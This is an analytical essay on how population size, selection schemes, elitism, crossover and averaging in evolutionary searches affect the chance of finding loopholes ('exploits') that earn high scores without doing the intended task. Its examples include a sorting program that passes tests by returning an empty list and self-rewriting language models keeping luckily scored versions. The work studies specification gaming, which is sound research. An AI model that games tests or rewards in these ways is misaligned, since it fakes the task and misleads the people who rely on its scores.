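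The second effect helps the exploit, because larger tournaments give each string more chances to be drawn. Cantú-Paz's experiments drew contestants without replacement, so every string took part. If the algorithm instead draws each contestant from the whole population, pairwise tournaments miss any given string in about 13.5 percent of generations. Even an exploit that wins every tournament it enters then dies out about 20 percent of the time, including losses in later generations while it is still rare. With tournaments of four, it dies out only about 2 percent of the time.

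### Elitism

An elitist algorithm copies its best candidates unchanged into the next generation, so it cannot lose its best candidate if scores are exact. *On Proportions of Fit Individuals in Population of Mutation-Based Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) contrasts elitist algorithms with non-elitist ones, which generate every member of the new population afresh. Rudolph, in *Takeover Times of Noisy Non-Generational Selection Rules that Undo Extinction*, studies a related safeguard that reverses the last selection step whenever it would eliminate the best individual.

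This kind of protection can matter even without noise. In one scheme that Rudolph analyzed in the earlier paper, the better of two random strings overwrites a third chosen at random. The single best string disappears in almost half of all runs because other strings overwrite it.

But elitism protects a pattern only if the string containing it scores high enough to be kept. In the eight-bit example, keeping the best string would save B or C, which have 6 points each, but not A, which has 5 points and the only copy of `1111` in the first half. Suppose one string in a population has an exploit worth ten points, and the rest of each string is 100-bit one-max. That string has the top score about 33 percent of the time in a population of 100, but only about 12 percent of the time in a population of 1,000, because more ordinary strings have a chance to outscore it. For a fixed number of protected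 places, a larger population therefore makes elitism less likely to save a moderately valuable exploit, though an exploit worth a million points would be saved in either population.

Noisy scores complicate this, because the algorithm can either keep a string's old score or score it again. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise (2024)* analyzes an elitist algorithm that rescores its current best string in every round. Without rescoring, a string with one lucky score could block all its offspring for a long time, since they would all look worse. But with rescoring, one unlucky score can eliminate a good string.

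Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, compared storing scores with rescoring in an algorithm that keeps one string and tries one mutation at a time. The task was to maximize the number of ones before the first zero. With stored scores, the algorithm still worked efficiently when noise affected a constant share of evaluations. With rescoring, the share it could tolerate fell roughly as the inverse square of the string's length. They attribute the difference to mutation usually being able to produce a string good enough to match a lucky stored score, so that such a score blocks progress only temporarily. That may not hold for a rare exploit, which might not appear again soon if a rival's lucky score keeps it out the first time.

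The same choice arises in searches with language models. *Feedback Over Form (2026)*, which evolved pipelines of small models for writing code, scored each pipeline once during the search. Averages over five new runs were 5 to 7 percent lower than the search scores, a sign that selection had favored lucky pipelines.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version only if it scores better on a small, reused set of test items. With 16 items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on fresh items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang suggest that an inflated score can keep the current version in place because later versions have to beat it, though their experiments did not isolate this effect. If the effect is real, it would help an exploit that got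 a lucky score early and hurt one that appeared after another candidate's lucky score.

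## Does population size still matter when mutation keeps making new variants?

Population size still matters, but much of its effect comes from the total number of candidates that a run scores. The supply model assumes that a search draws candidates only once, in the first generation. With mutation, every later candidate is another chance to find an exploit, and an exploit that selection has discarded can appear again.

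### Counting every candidate

Suppose each new candidate is the exploit with the same probability r, whatever came before it. A run of G generations scores nG candidates, so the chance that it generates the exploit at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(nG)

If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of being the exploit, a population of 100 that runs for 100 generations scores 10,000 candidates and has a 1 percent chance of generating it. Raising the population to 10,000 increases the chance to about 63 percent, but so does keeping the population at 100 and running it for 10,000 generations. Under this model, population size matters only when it raises the total number of candidates scored.

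The split between population and generations still makes no difference when selection can lose new exploits, because the survival chance hardly depends on population size once the population is reasonably large. At p = 0.5565, a single copy survives about 20 percent of the time, so about one in five million candidates is an exploit that survives. A million candidates then give an 18 percent chance of finding one, and it takes about five million to get back to 63 percent.

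### The sampling rate depends on the parents

In a real search, r is not constant, because mutation starts from existing candidates. If an exploit requires ten specific bits and each bit has a 1 percent chance of mutating, a parent with nine correct bits produces the exploit about once in 110 offspring. A parent with eight correct bits takes about 10,800 offspring on average, and one with five takes about 10.5 billion. A random ten-bit string matches the exploit about once in 1,024 draws, so mutating parents with too few correct bits can be far slower than guessing at random.

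The chance that mutation produces a rare variant can depend heavily on the parents. In *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, Neyfakh, Baranova and Mizrokhi (2006) simulated simple cells whose genes control the intake and use of a nutrient. Each cell was scored from 0 to 1 on how steady it kept two internal substances when the outside supply changed. The best random cell scored 0.07, and most scored far lower. After several thousand generations of mutation and selection, the best cells scored between 0.25 and 0.60. Their parents routinely produced cells this good, which random sampling would almost never have found.

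When r changes during a run, two searches with the same number of evaluations can have very different chances of finding an exploit. The next table uses invented rates to compare two ways to use a million evaluations.

| Sampling rate during the run | 100 candidates, 10,000 generations | 10,000 candidates, 100 generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | 63% |
| Rises to 1 in 1,000 after generation 200 | over 99.9% | 63% |
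| Falls to zero after generation 50 | 0.5% | 39% |

In the second row, the search needs 200 generations to get near the loophole, and the large population runs out of budget first. In the third row, the search moves away from the loophole after 50 generations, perhaps because it has settled on the intended solution. The large population does better there because it scores 500,000 candidates before that happens, compared with 5,000 for the small one. (The table assumes that both populations move at the same speed, which is only roughly true.)

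Neyfakh and colleagues also varied the population size. Larger populations usually improved faster and levelled off at a higher score, but the effect was substantial only up to about 1,000 organisms. Because every run had the same number of generations, larger populations also had more evaluations, yet beyond that size even the extra evaluations improved the results little.

Neyfakh and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why larger populations reached higher scores: they start with more varied organisms, weed out slightly harmful mutations better, and are more likely to pick the best of several helpful ones. Any of these benefits could plausibly stop growing beyond some population size. But the comparison tracked average scores over ten populations of each size, and an average can level off while the chance of a rare find keeps growing. No two of their runs produced exactly the same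 organism, so there were still many organisms left to find.

### One large run or many small ones

With a constant r, a hundred separate runs of 100 candidates for 100 generations have the same 63 percent chance as one run of 10,000 candidates for 100 generations. Splitting a run also makes no difference in the gambler's ruin model if the exploit fits inside one partition. For twenty 4-bit traps, a population of 204 fails to keep a given building block about 5 percent of the time. A population of 51 fails about 47 percent of the time, but the chance that four such populations all fail is 0.47^4, or about 5 percent.

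But if the exploit needs the right pattern in all twenty partitions, the single large population does far better. The population of 204 gets all twenty right about 36 percent of the time. Each population of 51 has only about a 53 percent chance per partition, and the four runs can't combine the partitions they get right, so the chance that any of them gets all twenty is about one in 90,000.

This fits the more general analysis in *Are Multiple Runs of Genetic Algorithms Better than One?* (Cantú-Paz and Goldberg, 2003), which compared a single run with several independent runs using the same total computation. In most cases, a single run with the largest population that the computation allowed reached a better solution. The analysis covered only functions that add up separate contributions, though Cantú-Paz and Goldberg thought it might extend to functions that come close to this. A 1999 analysis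 by Goldberg found an exception, in which small populations with restarts do better when the contributions have exponentially different weights.

Small populations can also do better when candidates compete too early. In *A Large Population Size Can Be Unhelpful in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2012) studied a function called TrapZeros. Strings that begin with `00` generally score better than strings that begin with `11`, and they lead toward a second-best peak at all zeros. But a string that begins with a long enough block of ones (about 50 for a string of 1,000 bits) scores better than any string that begins with `00`, and the search can climb from there to the best string, which is all ones.

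The algorithm mutates every string once per generation and keeps the best half of parents and offspring combined. With a population of one, it starts with `11` a quarter of the time. It then usually builds up the block of ones undisturbed, because switching to `00` would take two particular flips at once. For long strings, it therefore has close to a 1/4 chance of reaching the best string in a number of generations proportional to the square of the length. At least one of twenty independent runs would succeed about 99.7 percent of the time.

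A large population almost certainly contains some strings that begin with `00`, and these take over before any other string can complete the block. Chen and colleagues proved that if the population is at least on the order of ℓ/ln ℓ, where ℓ is the string length, the search almost surely needs more than polynomial time. Twenty hill climbers would very probably find an exploit at the all-ones string and one large population would not, but the large population would be more dangerous if the exploit were at all zeros.

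### What parallel hardware changes

With enough processors, a large population can finish a generation as quickly as a small one, because all its candidates can be scored at once. Suppose one evaluation takes an hour and 10,000 processors are available. A population of 10,000 would score a million candidates over 100 generations, in about four days. A population of 100 would leave 9,900 processors idle and need more than a year to score as many. In four days it would score only 10,000 candidates, so its chance of generating the one-in-a-million exploit would be 1 percent, compared with 63 percent for the larger population.

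But the idle processors could run 99 other populations of 100, which would bring the chance back to 63 percent. More hardware allows more evaluations before a deadline, and one large population is only one way to use them. *On the Scalability of Parallel Genetic Algorithms* (Cantú-Paz and Goldberg, 1999) describes a single large population as generally the easiest way, because everything known about configuring an ordinary genetic algorithm still applies. That convenience may be one reason to expect larger populations as hardware grows.

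### Crossover against mutation

Goldberg and colleagues described a boundary in population size. A search with a smaller population depends on chance or on later repair by mutation. With a larger population, crossover can combine good decisions made in many partitions at the same time, even on problems where hill climbing leads away from the best solution.

Mutation repairs some losses much faster than others. If a population of 100 has lost the better value of one bit, a mutation rate of 1 percent restores about one copy per generation. If each copy has a 20 percent chance of surviving, the repair takes about five generations. If the population has settled on `0000` in a 4-bit trap, mutation must flip all four bits at once, which at the same rate happens about once in 100 million offspring.

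Sastry and Goldberg (2004), in *Let's Get Ready to Rumble*, compared crossover and mutation on equal terms. They assumed that the fitness function is a sum over m partitions of k bits, and that both operators know where the partitions are. The crossover algorithm uses a population sized by the gambler's ruin model, has no mutation, and swaps whole building blocks between parents. The mutation algorithm has no population. It starts with one random string, tries all 2^k patterns in the first partition, keeps the best, and moves on to the next partition. This takes

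(2^k − 1) × m + 1

evaluations. For twenty 4-bit traps, that is 301. By their formulas, crossover needs a population of about 209 for about 25 generations, or roughly 5,200 evaluations. In general, mutation wins by a factor on the order of √k × ln m when scores are exact.

Noise reverses the result because the mutation algorithm has to score each string many times to compare strings reliably, while a population averages out noise as it goes. If the scoring noise has the same variance as the fitness of random strings, the formulas give about 40,000 evaluations for mutation and 10,400 for crossover. With a fixed ratio of noise to fitness variance, crossover's advantage grows on the order of m√k/ln m. Averages over 900 runs agreed well with the predicted ratios, both with and without noise.

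The condition that the partitions are known is very strong. Sastry and Goldberg acknowledge that they generally aren't, and cite an earlier result that mutation without this information needs on the order of m^k × ln m evaluations, or roughly half a million for the twenty traps, ignoring constant factors. The comparison therefore suggests that a search without a population can find a loophole in few evaluations if its mutations happen to change the right group of positions together, and that a population helps much more if they don't or if scores are noisy.

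Even without mutation, a search may not need its full population for the whole run. In *Improving Genetic Algorithms Performance via Deterministic Population Shrinkage*, Laredo, Fernandes and colleagues (2009) first found the smallest population that solved a set of trap problems in at least 98 percent of runs. They then shrank the population on fixed schedules, several of which kept the success rate while using fewer evaluations. The savings were clearest on problems that required large populations. The initial population was the only source of variation in these runs, so the early generations needed the most candidate solutions.

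### Theorems about slower searches

Computer scientists have also proved runtime theorems about how population size affects the expected number of evaluations a search needs to find the best string. These theorems apply directly to an exploit only if the exploit is the best string. Many of them concern a simple algorithm that keeps n strings. In each round, it picks one at random, mutates it, adds the result and discards the worst of the n + 1 strings.

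On one-max, this algorithm needs on the order of nℓ + ℓ ln ℓ evaluations, a result that Belder, Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *Improved Runtime Bound for the (μ + 1) EA on BinVal*, credit to Witt. For 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, a population of 700 therefore needs about 90 times as many evaluations as a single string. Belder and colleagues studied a different function, in which each bit outweighs all later bits combined. They proved that, for populations well below ℓ/ln ℓ, the algorithm needs more evaluations on this function than on one-max by at most a factor on the order of ln n × ln ℓ. The previous bound grew with the fifth power of the population size.

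This kind of slowdown is natural on easy problems, where one string would be enough and the rest are mostly idle. He and Yao (2013), in *Average Drift Analysis and Population Scalability*, proved that a population cannot reduce the expected number of evaluations for any elitist algorithm when a higher score always means less expected time to the optimum. They also showed that a population sometimes increases the expected number of generations, which makes the search slower even when strings are scored in parallel.

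The slowdown can be much worse. Lengler and Zou (2019), in *Exponential Slowdown for Larger Populations*, considered monotone functions, on which changing any 0 to a 1 always raises the score. Their theorem, with the symbols used here, is as follows. For every constant c > 0 there are constants n₀, η > 0 and ρ > 0 such that, for all sufficiently long strings and every population size n from n₀ to ℓ, some monotone function takes the algorithm with mutation rate c/ℓ at least

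exp(ρℓ / (n^(1−η) × ln² n))

steps (rounded down), both in expectation and with a probability that approaches 1 as ℓ grows. This is more than any polynomial in ℓ, and it is exponential if n is a constant. With a population of one and c ≤ 1, the same algorithm solves every monotone function in time only slightly more than proportional to ℓ.

The hard functions give very large weights to a small group of bits, and the group changes as the search advances. When one string improves in the current group, it and its descendants outrank all the other strings, even if mutation damages the descendants' remaining bits. Selection does not act against this damage until the old strings are gone, whereas in a population of one it acts immediately because there are no old strings to replace. If a damaged descendant makes the next improvement before then, its own descendants inherit the damage, and the cycle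 repeats.

Lengler and Zou describe these functions as rather artificial, and the effect requires improvements to arrive at an intermediate rate. If improvements are too rare, the population collapses into copies of one string before the next improvement and then behaves like a population of one. In the other direction, Witt constructed functions on which a population larger by a constant factor cuts the time from exponential to polynomial. For a fitness function whose weights change over time, *Large Population Sizes and Crossover Help in Dynamic Environments* (2020) reports that a larger population lets the search tolerate a higher mutation rate, and that crossover makes this benefit much larger.

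## How does population size affect exploits that need several changes?

A larger population can take longer to find an exploit that needs several changes. If the exploit needs two changes and the first is harmful without the second, a medium-sized population can be slower to find it than either a small or a large one.

Biologists call this problem crossing a fitness valley, or a fitness plateau if the first change is useless but not harmful. In the eight-bit example, changing a half from `0000` to `1111` means crossing a valley, because every form in between scores worse than `0000`.

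### Takeover and tunneling

In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculated how long a population without crossover takes to get across a fitness valley, and they described two routes.

In a small population, the first change can spread to every candidate by chance, even if it is slightly harmful. Any later candidate can then acquire the second change, a route called takeover below. In a large population, a harmful first change almost never takes over, but small groups of candidates keep arising that carry it for a short time, and one of these candidates may acquire the second change before its group dies out. Biologists call this route stochastic tunneling. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak analyzed it in 2004 for both neutral and harmful first changes.

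The formulas use four quantities besides the population size n:

- μ₁ is the chance that an offspring of the original candidate acquires the first change.
- μ₂ is the chance that a carrier's offspring acquires the second.
- δ is the cost of the first change, so that a carrier leaves 1 − δ times as many offspring as the original.
- s is the advantage of the complete exploit, measured in the same way.

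The expected number of generations by takeover is

1/(nμ₁F) + 1/(nμ₂(s + δ)), with F = (e^δ − 1)/(e^(nδ) − 1)

Here F is the chance that the descendants of one carrier take over the population. If the first change is neutral, F is 1/n. A larger population then produces more carriers, but each is less likely to take over, so the two effects cancel in the first term. If the change is harmful, F falls exponentially as the population grows.

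The expected number of generations by tunneling is approximately

1/(nμ₁S), with S = (−δ + √(δ² + 4μ₂s))/2

S is the chance that a carrier of the first change has a descendant that acquires the second change and survives. It is close to √(μ₂s) if the first change is neutral and close to μ₂s/δ if it is clearly harmful. Since S does not depend on the population size n, doubling n halves the wait for the exploit.

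The square root comes from how a neutral group of carriers drifts. Such a group has roughly a 1/T chance of lasting T generations. If it does, it grows to about T carriers and produces about T² candidates over its lifetime. It needs about 1/(μ₂s) candidates to produce a surviving exploit, so it has to last about 1/√(μ₂s) generations. A harmful change rarely spreads beyond 1/δ carriers, which cuts this process short.

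### A worked example

In one set of simulations, Weissman and colleagues used μ₁ = 1 in 100,000, μ₂ = 1 in a million, δ = 0.007 and s = 0.1. The next table applies their formulas to these values, and to the same values with a neutral first change. (The worked numbers here and below are original calculations. For 1,000 candidates and a harmful change, the calculation adds the rates of the two routes.)

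| Population size | Generations, neutral first change | Generations, harmful first change | Candidates scored, harmful first change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 200,000 | 238,000 | 24 million |
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 4.8 million | 4.8 billion |
| 10,000 | 34,000 | 700,000 | 7.0 billion |

When the first change is neutral, larger populations find the exploit faster across the whole range of sizes. When the first change is harmful, a population of 1,000 takes about 20 times as long as a population of 100. This is because it is too large for the harmful change to take over easily, but has too few carriers of that change for fast tunneling, in which a carrier gains the next change before the first has taken over. A population needs about 29,500 candidates before tunneling makes it as fast as a population of 100.

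If the search is limited to a fixed number of evaluations rather than generations, the population of 100 does best by far, and medium-sized populations are no longer the worst. Once tunneling dominates, the search needs about seven billion evaluations regardless of population size, because increasing the population reduces the number of generations only proportionally. When the first change is neutral, a small population also needs the fewest evaluations, at 20 million compared with about 340 million for a population of 10,000.

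These figures assume that the first change reduces fitness very little. In a genetic algorithm with pairwise tournaments, a string that wins a fraction p of its tournaments leaves about 2p offspring, so an ordinary bit in 100-bit one-max gives an advantage or disadvantage of about 0.11. If the first change carries a disadvantage of that size, the exploit gives an equal advantage, and each bit mutates 1 percent of the time, tunneling becomes more likely than takeover at only about 23 strings. Most genetic algorithms have larger populations, so they would find such an exploit by tunneling. In an elitist algorithm with exact scores, a harmful change can't take over a population of any size, because the algorithm always keeps a copy of the better original.

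### Competition from an easier improvement

In the cases so far, the population had no other improvement to find. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, added a rival change that helps immediately but leads to a lower peak. In their model, the population can no longer reach the higher peak once the rival spreads, so it has to make the crossing before then.

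Suppose an immediate improvement raises fitness by 5 percent and a rival exploit raises it by 10 percent, but the first step toward the exploit lowers fitness by 0.7 percent, and mutation rates are equal. Ochs and Desai's formula for small populations gives about a 30 percent chance of ending at the exploit with 10 candidates, but only 4 percent with 100. The chance keeps falling as the population grows, until tunneling becomes common enough to raise it again. In their analysis, which they compared with simulations of 1,000 trials per setting, medium-sized populations were the most likely to take the immediate improvement.

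A medium-sized population is the least likely to find the exploit when the intended solution is the easy improvement and the exploit lies across a fitness valley. When the exploit is the easy improvement, a population of that size is the most likely to settle on it and miss the intended solution.

*Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) found that dividing a population into groups speeds up valley crossing significantly only if each group is small enough to cross by takeover on its own. In the worked example, the fastest of 100 separate populations of 100 would cross in about 15,000 generations, compared with 700,000 for one population of 10,000. For exploits that need the right pattern in many partitions, by contrast, one large population does better than several small ones.

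### More than two changes

An extra neutral step reduces the chance of finding an exploit by less than its mutation rate suggests. Suppose an exploit needs a third change that also has a one-in-a-million mutation rate, and both intermediate forms are neutral. Tunneling then becomes only about 18 times less likely per carrier of the first change, because a group of carriers that happens to drift to a large size produces many further variants. But the population must be well above 56,000 for tunneling to work, compared with about 3,200 for two changes. If each intermediate form instead reduces fitness by 0.7 percent, the third change makes tunneling about 7,000 times less likely.

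The crossing is also faster when the changes can occur in any order. Five changes can occur in 120 orders. Weissman and colleagues show that if all the intermediate forms are clearly and equally harmful, allowing every order makes the crossing 120 times as fast as allowing only one. If the intermediate forms are neutral, it is only about 14 times as fast, because the paths share the same large groups of carriers.

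### An experiment with digital organisms

LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, tested the effect of population size in Avida, where small computer programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. Each population started with a program of 15 instructions, just enough to reproduce. Programs received more processing time if they also performed any of nine logic operations on binary numbers, each of which LaBar and Adami counted as a trait.

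They ran 100 populations at each of four sizes (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 programs) for 250,000 generations, and later added sizes from 20 to 90. The table shows the results for the four main sizes.

| Population size | Populations that died out | Median traits among survivors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 47 of 100 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 |

The added sizes also had a median of zero traits, and one of the 100 populations of 20 died out. Program length followed a similar pattern. The median was 35 instructions at size 10 and 36 at size 10,000, and programs were shortest at around size 50. Longer programs tended to have more traits (a rank correlation of about 0.72).

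Small and large populations evolved new traits in different ways. In small populations, slightly harmful insertions spread by chance and left extra instructions that later mutations could turn into traits. The largest populations usually kept only insertions that helped immediately. Such insertions were rare, but large populations produced enough offspring to find them, so they did not need to go through harmful intermediate steps.

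Longer programs also mutate more, since each instruction can mutate when it is copied. This higher mutation rate explains part of the small populations' advantage. When LaBar and Adami fixed the mutation rate per program, none of the populations of 10 died out, but their median fell from four traits to two. That was still higher than the median at any other population size.

The advantage disappeared when deletions were nine times as common as insertions. Just one population of 10 individuals died out, but only the largest populations still had a median above zero. In another version, inserted instructions did nothing until a later mutation changed them. Very small and large populations again evolved the most traits, though only two of the 100 populations of 10 individuals survived.

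The median of four also excludes the populations that went extinct. If those 47 populations count as having no traits, the median of all 100 falls between the third- and fourth-lowest survivors. A designer running only one population of 10 would have had a nearly even chance of ending up with nothing. However, the surviving small populations did far better per evaluation than their trait counts suggest, because a population of 10 produced about 2.5 million offspring over a full run, compared with 2.5 billion for a population of 10,000.

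Populations of 10 are unusually small, even for a genetic algorithm. LaBar and Adami attribute the effect's appearance at this size to the short starting programs, in which about 80 percent of insertions were lethal and most of the rest did serious damage. They expect the same effect in larger populations where insertions do less harm. The traits were also operations the experimenters wanted to reward, not exploits. The experiment is evidence about how populations reach complicated solutions, and it applies to exploits only if they require similar preparatory changes.

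A later experiment suggests that population size also affects which solutions a population can keep. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 programs each and 100 populations of 10,000 each. The large populations reached higher fitness, but their programs could be slightly damaged in many ways. When they moved the programs into populations of 50 for 1,000 generations, those from large populations lost a median of 6 percent of their fitness, while those from small populations lost 1 percent. An exploit that depends on many finely adjusted details may therefore need a large population to maintain it.

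### Can crossover assemble an exploit from parts?

Crossover could avoid the valley by combining two changes that arose in different candidates. This works much better if selection rewards each change on its own.

A 20-bit exploit might consist of two 10-bit halves. In a random population of 10,000, each half has about ten copies. If crossover always cuts between the halves, an offspring has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting both, the same as a new random string. But if each half raises a string's score and spreads to a tenth of the population, about one offspring in 100 gets both, so the next generation contains about 100 copies of the exploit.

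Crossover can also break up the exploit once it exists. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that a little recombination can speed up valley crossing by several orders of magnitude, while a lot slows it down. The effect reverses when the chance of separating the two changes is about equal to the exploit's advantage. For a 10 percent advantage and one random cut in a 100-bit string, the two positions would be about ten apart. When recombination is frequent and the first change is clearly harmful, the crossing time in large populations grows exponentially with population size, so a larger population makes the exploit much harder to find.

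### The Royal Road experiments

The building-block hypothesis is that genetic algorithms succeed by joining short, high-scoring patterns into longer, better ones. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) designed a fitness function that should have suited this process. It divided a 64-bit string into eight 8-bit blocks and gave 8 points for each block of all ones, plus bonuses when neighboring blocks were complete.

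With a population of 128, crossover reduced the average time to find the best string from 1,022 generations to 590. But removing the bonuses for intermediate combinations, which were meant to guide the search, reduced the average further, from 590 to 427.

The cause was hitchhiking. A string with two neighboring blocks scored 32 points, compared with 8 for a string with one block. Descendants of the two-block string took over within a few generations, carrying along any zeros in the rest of the string. Completed blocks elsewhere became scarce or vanished, and the search had to find them again. An exploit with separately rewarded parts could lose a part in the same way if something more valuable spread first.

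*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, a follow-up by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, used only the eight basic blocks and compared the genetic algorithm with a simple hill climber. The hill climber flips one random bit at a time and keeps the new string unless it scores worse. Over 200 runs, it needed an average of 6,179 evaluations, while the genetic algorithm needed 61,334.

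Two other hill climbers, which accepted only improvements, never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest explain that the successful one could move across plateaus because it also accepted equal scores. An incomplete block adds nothing to the score, so its bits can change freely until they are all ones, which takes about 301 evaluations for a single eight-bit block. A search may therefore need neither a population nor crossover to find an exploit whose intermediate forms are all neutral.

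### Population size and linkage

A possible explanation for these results, based on the theory from Goldberg's group, is that the populations were too small. By the supply formula, a random population of 128 strings has only about a 39 percent chance of containing any given eight-bit block, so it starts with about three of the eight blocks on average. A population of about 1,300 strings would have a 95 percent chance of starting with all eight.

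Later experiments partly support this explanation. Mitchell and colleagues used a population of 2,000, slower selection and unused positions between the blocks. Hitchhiking fell significantly, and the population kept copies of every basic block throughout each run. Mitchell and colleagues changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the larger population contributed.

In *Evaluating the Seeding Genetic Algorithm*, Meadows, Riddle and colleagues instead supplied blocks by scoring a large random sample, saving some of the better strings, and occasionally using one as a parent. Even including the work of scoring the sample, this reduced the time to solve the Royal Road problem by about two-thirds. On a string of twelve 5-bit traps, a standard genetic algorithm failed in more than 15,000 tests, while the seeded version solved the problem in every run when the sample contained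 at least 25,000 strings.

A better supply of blocks doesn't guarantee that a genetic algorithm will beat hill climbing, though. A population of 1,300 would use up the hill climber's 6,179 evaluations in fewer than five generations. Mitchell and colleagues also analyzed an idealized genetic algorithm that identifies each block and never loses one. It would need only about 700 evaluations, but a real algorithm can't identify which patterns to save.

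Goldberg's group also emphasized linkage, which is how likely the positions of a building block are to stay together when crossover cuts a string. One random cut in a 64-bit string falls inside a block of eight adjacent bits about 11 percent of the time. If the same eight bits are spread from end to end, every cut separates some of them. A larger population supplies more copies of such a block but does not stop crossover from breaking them up. Some genetic algorithms try to learn which positions belong together, but this can be slow.

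Belding (2001) extended these experiments in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, when the building-block hypothesis was still controversial. Crossover is most likely to help find an exploit when each part earns points on its own, the population contains all the parts at once, and crossover keeps each part's positions together. Few designers would know whether an undiscovered loophole meets these conditions.

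## When does a larger population make an exploit less likely?

A larger population makes an exploit less likely when the exploit is easy to reach but scores lower than the intended solution. The same can happen when the search averages its candidates instead of keeping the best ones, as evolution strategies do.

### One trap, two roles

In the string of twenty 4-bit traps, `1111` scores 4 points and `0000` scores 3, but a search that flips one random bit at a time and keeps only improvements ends at `0000` in seven out of eight traps on average. It can reach `1111` only by starting there or by starting with three ones, and from three ones, three of the four possible flips lead toward `0000`.

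A population does better because selection prefers a carrier of `1111` to a carrier of `0000` with probability 0.5585. The gambler's ruin formula then gives the following chances, if the partitions are independent. (The worked numbers in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.)

| Population size | A given partition settles on `1111` | All twenty settle on `1111` | At least one settles on `0000` |
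| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 52% | 0.0002% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 77% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 95% | 34% | 66% |
| 300 | 99% | 78% | 22% |

The results of Cantú-Paz's experiments with populations of up to 300 closely matched the second column. In the smallest populations, the result depended largely on how many copies of `1111` were in the first generation.

If `1111` is the exploit, a larger population is more likely to find it. But suppose each partition controls one of twenty subtasks, `1111` performs the subtask properly, and `0000` fakes it well enough to earn 3 of the 4 points. A population of 50 then almost certainly ends up faking at least one subtask, while a population of 300 does so only 22 percent of the time. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the effect of population size depends on which pattern scores higher and which is easier to reach:

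| | Exploit is easier to reach | Exploit is harder to reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit scores higher | Likely at almost any size | More likely in a larger population |
| Exploit scores lower | Less likely in a larger population | Unlikely to take over at any size |

The table describes where a search ends up. A population of 300 is much less likely than a population of 50 to settle on `0000` in a given partition, even though it starts with about 19 copies of that pattern rather than about three. Someone will therefore see more exploits in the larger population if they inspect every candidate, but fewer if they inspect only the final one.

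A larger population also helps the intended solution only if it is large enough to contain that solution. If the better pattern needed 20 bits instead of four, with the same decision probability, it would take over less than 0.01 percent of the time in a population of 300 and about 0.2 percent in a population of 10,000. The easier exploit would take over almost every time at either size. In TrapZeros, a more extreme case, a large population reliably follows the easier path and almost never completes the long block of ones.

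Exploits and intended solutions can also score equally. Any program that passes every test gets full marks, including the sorting program that returns an empty list. When scores are equal, p is one half, and the chance that a pattern takes over equals its share of the population. If three-quarters of the full-mark candidates are exploits, an exploit takes over 75 percent of the time, whether there are 40 such candidates or 40,000.

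### Searches that average their candidates

An evolution strategy keeps one current solution, usually a long list of numbers such as the weights of a neural network. In each step, it makes n copies, adds different random noise to each, and scores them. It then moves the current solution by a weighted average of the noise, giving more weight to the noise in high-scoring copies, and discards the copies. An exploit found by one copy therefore affects the current solution only through that copy's share of the average.

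The size of that pull depends on how the strategy sets the weights. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used two versions. The canonical one, from the 1970s, averages only the best μ copies, called parents, and gives the copy ranked i a weight of

w_i = (ln(μ + 0.5) − ln i) / Σ_j (ln(μ + 0.5) − ln j)

where j runs from 1 to μ. With 50 parents, the best copy has 8.2 percent of the weight, whether it wins by one point or by a million. The other version, developed at OpenAI, uses all the copies. It replaces each score with a rank between 0 and 1 and divides by n, so the best copy's weight is just under 1/n.

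More recent work often uses z-scores, which subtract the population's average from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation. If one copy outscores n − 1 others that all score the same, its z-score is √(n − 1), however large its lead.

The next table shows the weight of such a lone find. Each version multiplies its weights by a different step size, so weights can be compared only within a row.

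| Version | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical, always 50 parents | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Canonical, half the copies are parents | 8.2% | 1.3% | 0.17% |
| Rank averaging | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Z-scores | 9.9% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

In the canonical version, adding copies without adding parents makes finding the exploit more likely without reducing its weight. In the other three rows, a larger population finds the exploit more often but gives each find less weight. With rank averaging, the two effects cancel. If one copy in 10,000 is the exploit, a population of 100 finds it in about 1 percent of steps and gives it a weight of 1 percent. A population of 10,000 finds it about once per step and gives it a weight of 0.01 percent. The exploit's average influence per step is the same, but the larger population spreads it over many more steps.

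### What a very large population follows

As the number of copies grows, their average depends less on luck. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) explains that an evolution strategy improves the expected score of a randomly perturbed copy. Averaging over perturbations smooths the fitness function, so a narrow peak counts for much less than its height suggests.

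Suppose the score around a solution falls off like a bell curve of width w, and the noise has standard deviation σ. In one dimension, smoothing multiplies the height of the peak by w/√(w² + σ²). A 100-point exploit with a width of 0.1σ is reduced to about 10 points, while a 20-point intended solution with a width of 2σ is reduced to about 18, so the strategy would favor the intended solution. If the exploit were worth 200 points, it would be reduced to about 20, and the strategy would favor the exploit.

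The penalty for narrowness compounds with each dimension. An exploit that is this narrow in ten directions loses a factor of about 10 billion, and even a payoff of a million points would not make up for that. (This applies to raw scores. Ranks also limit how much a huge payoff can count.)

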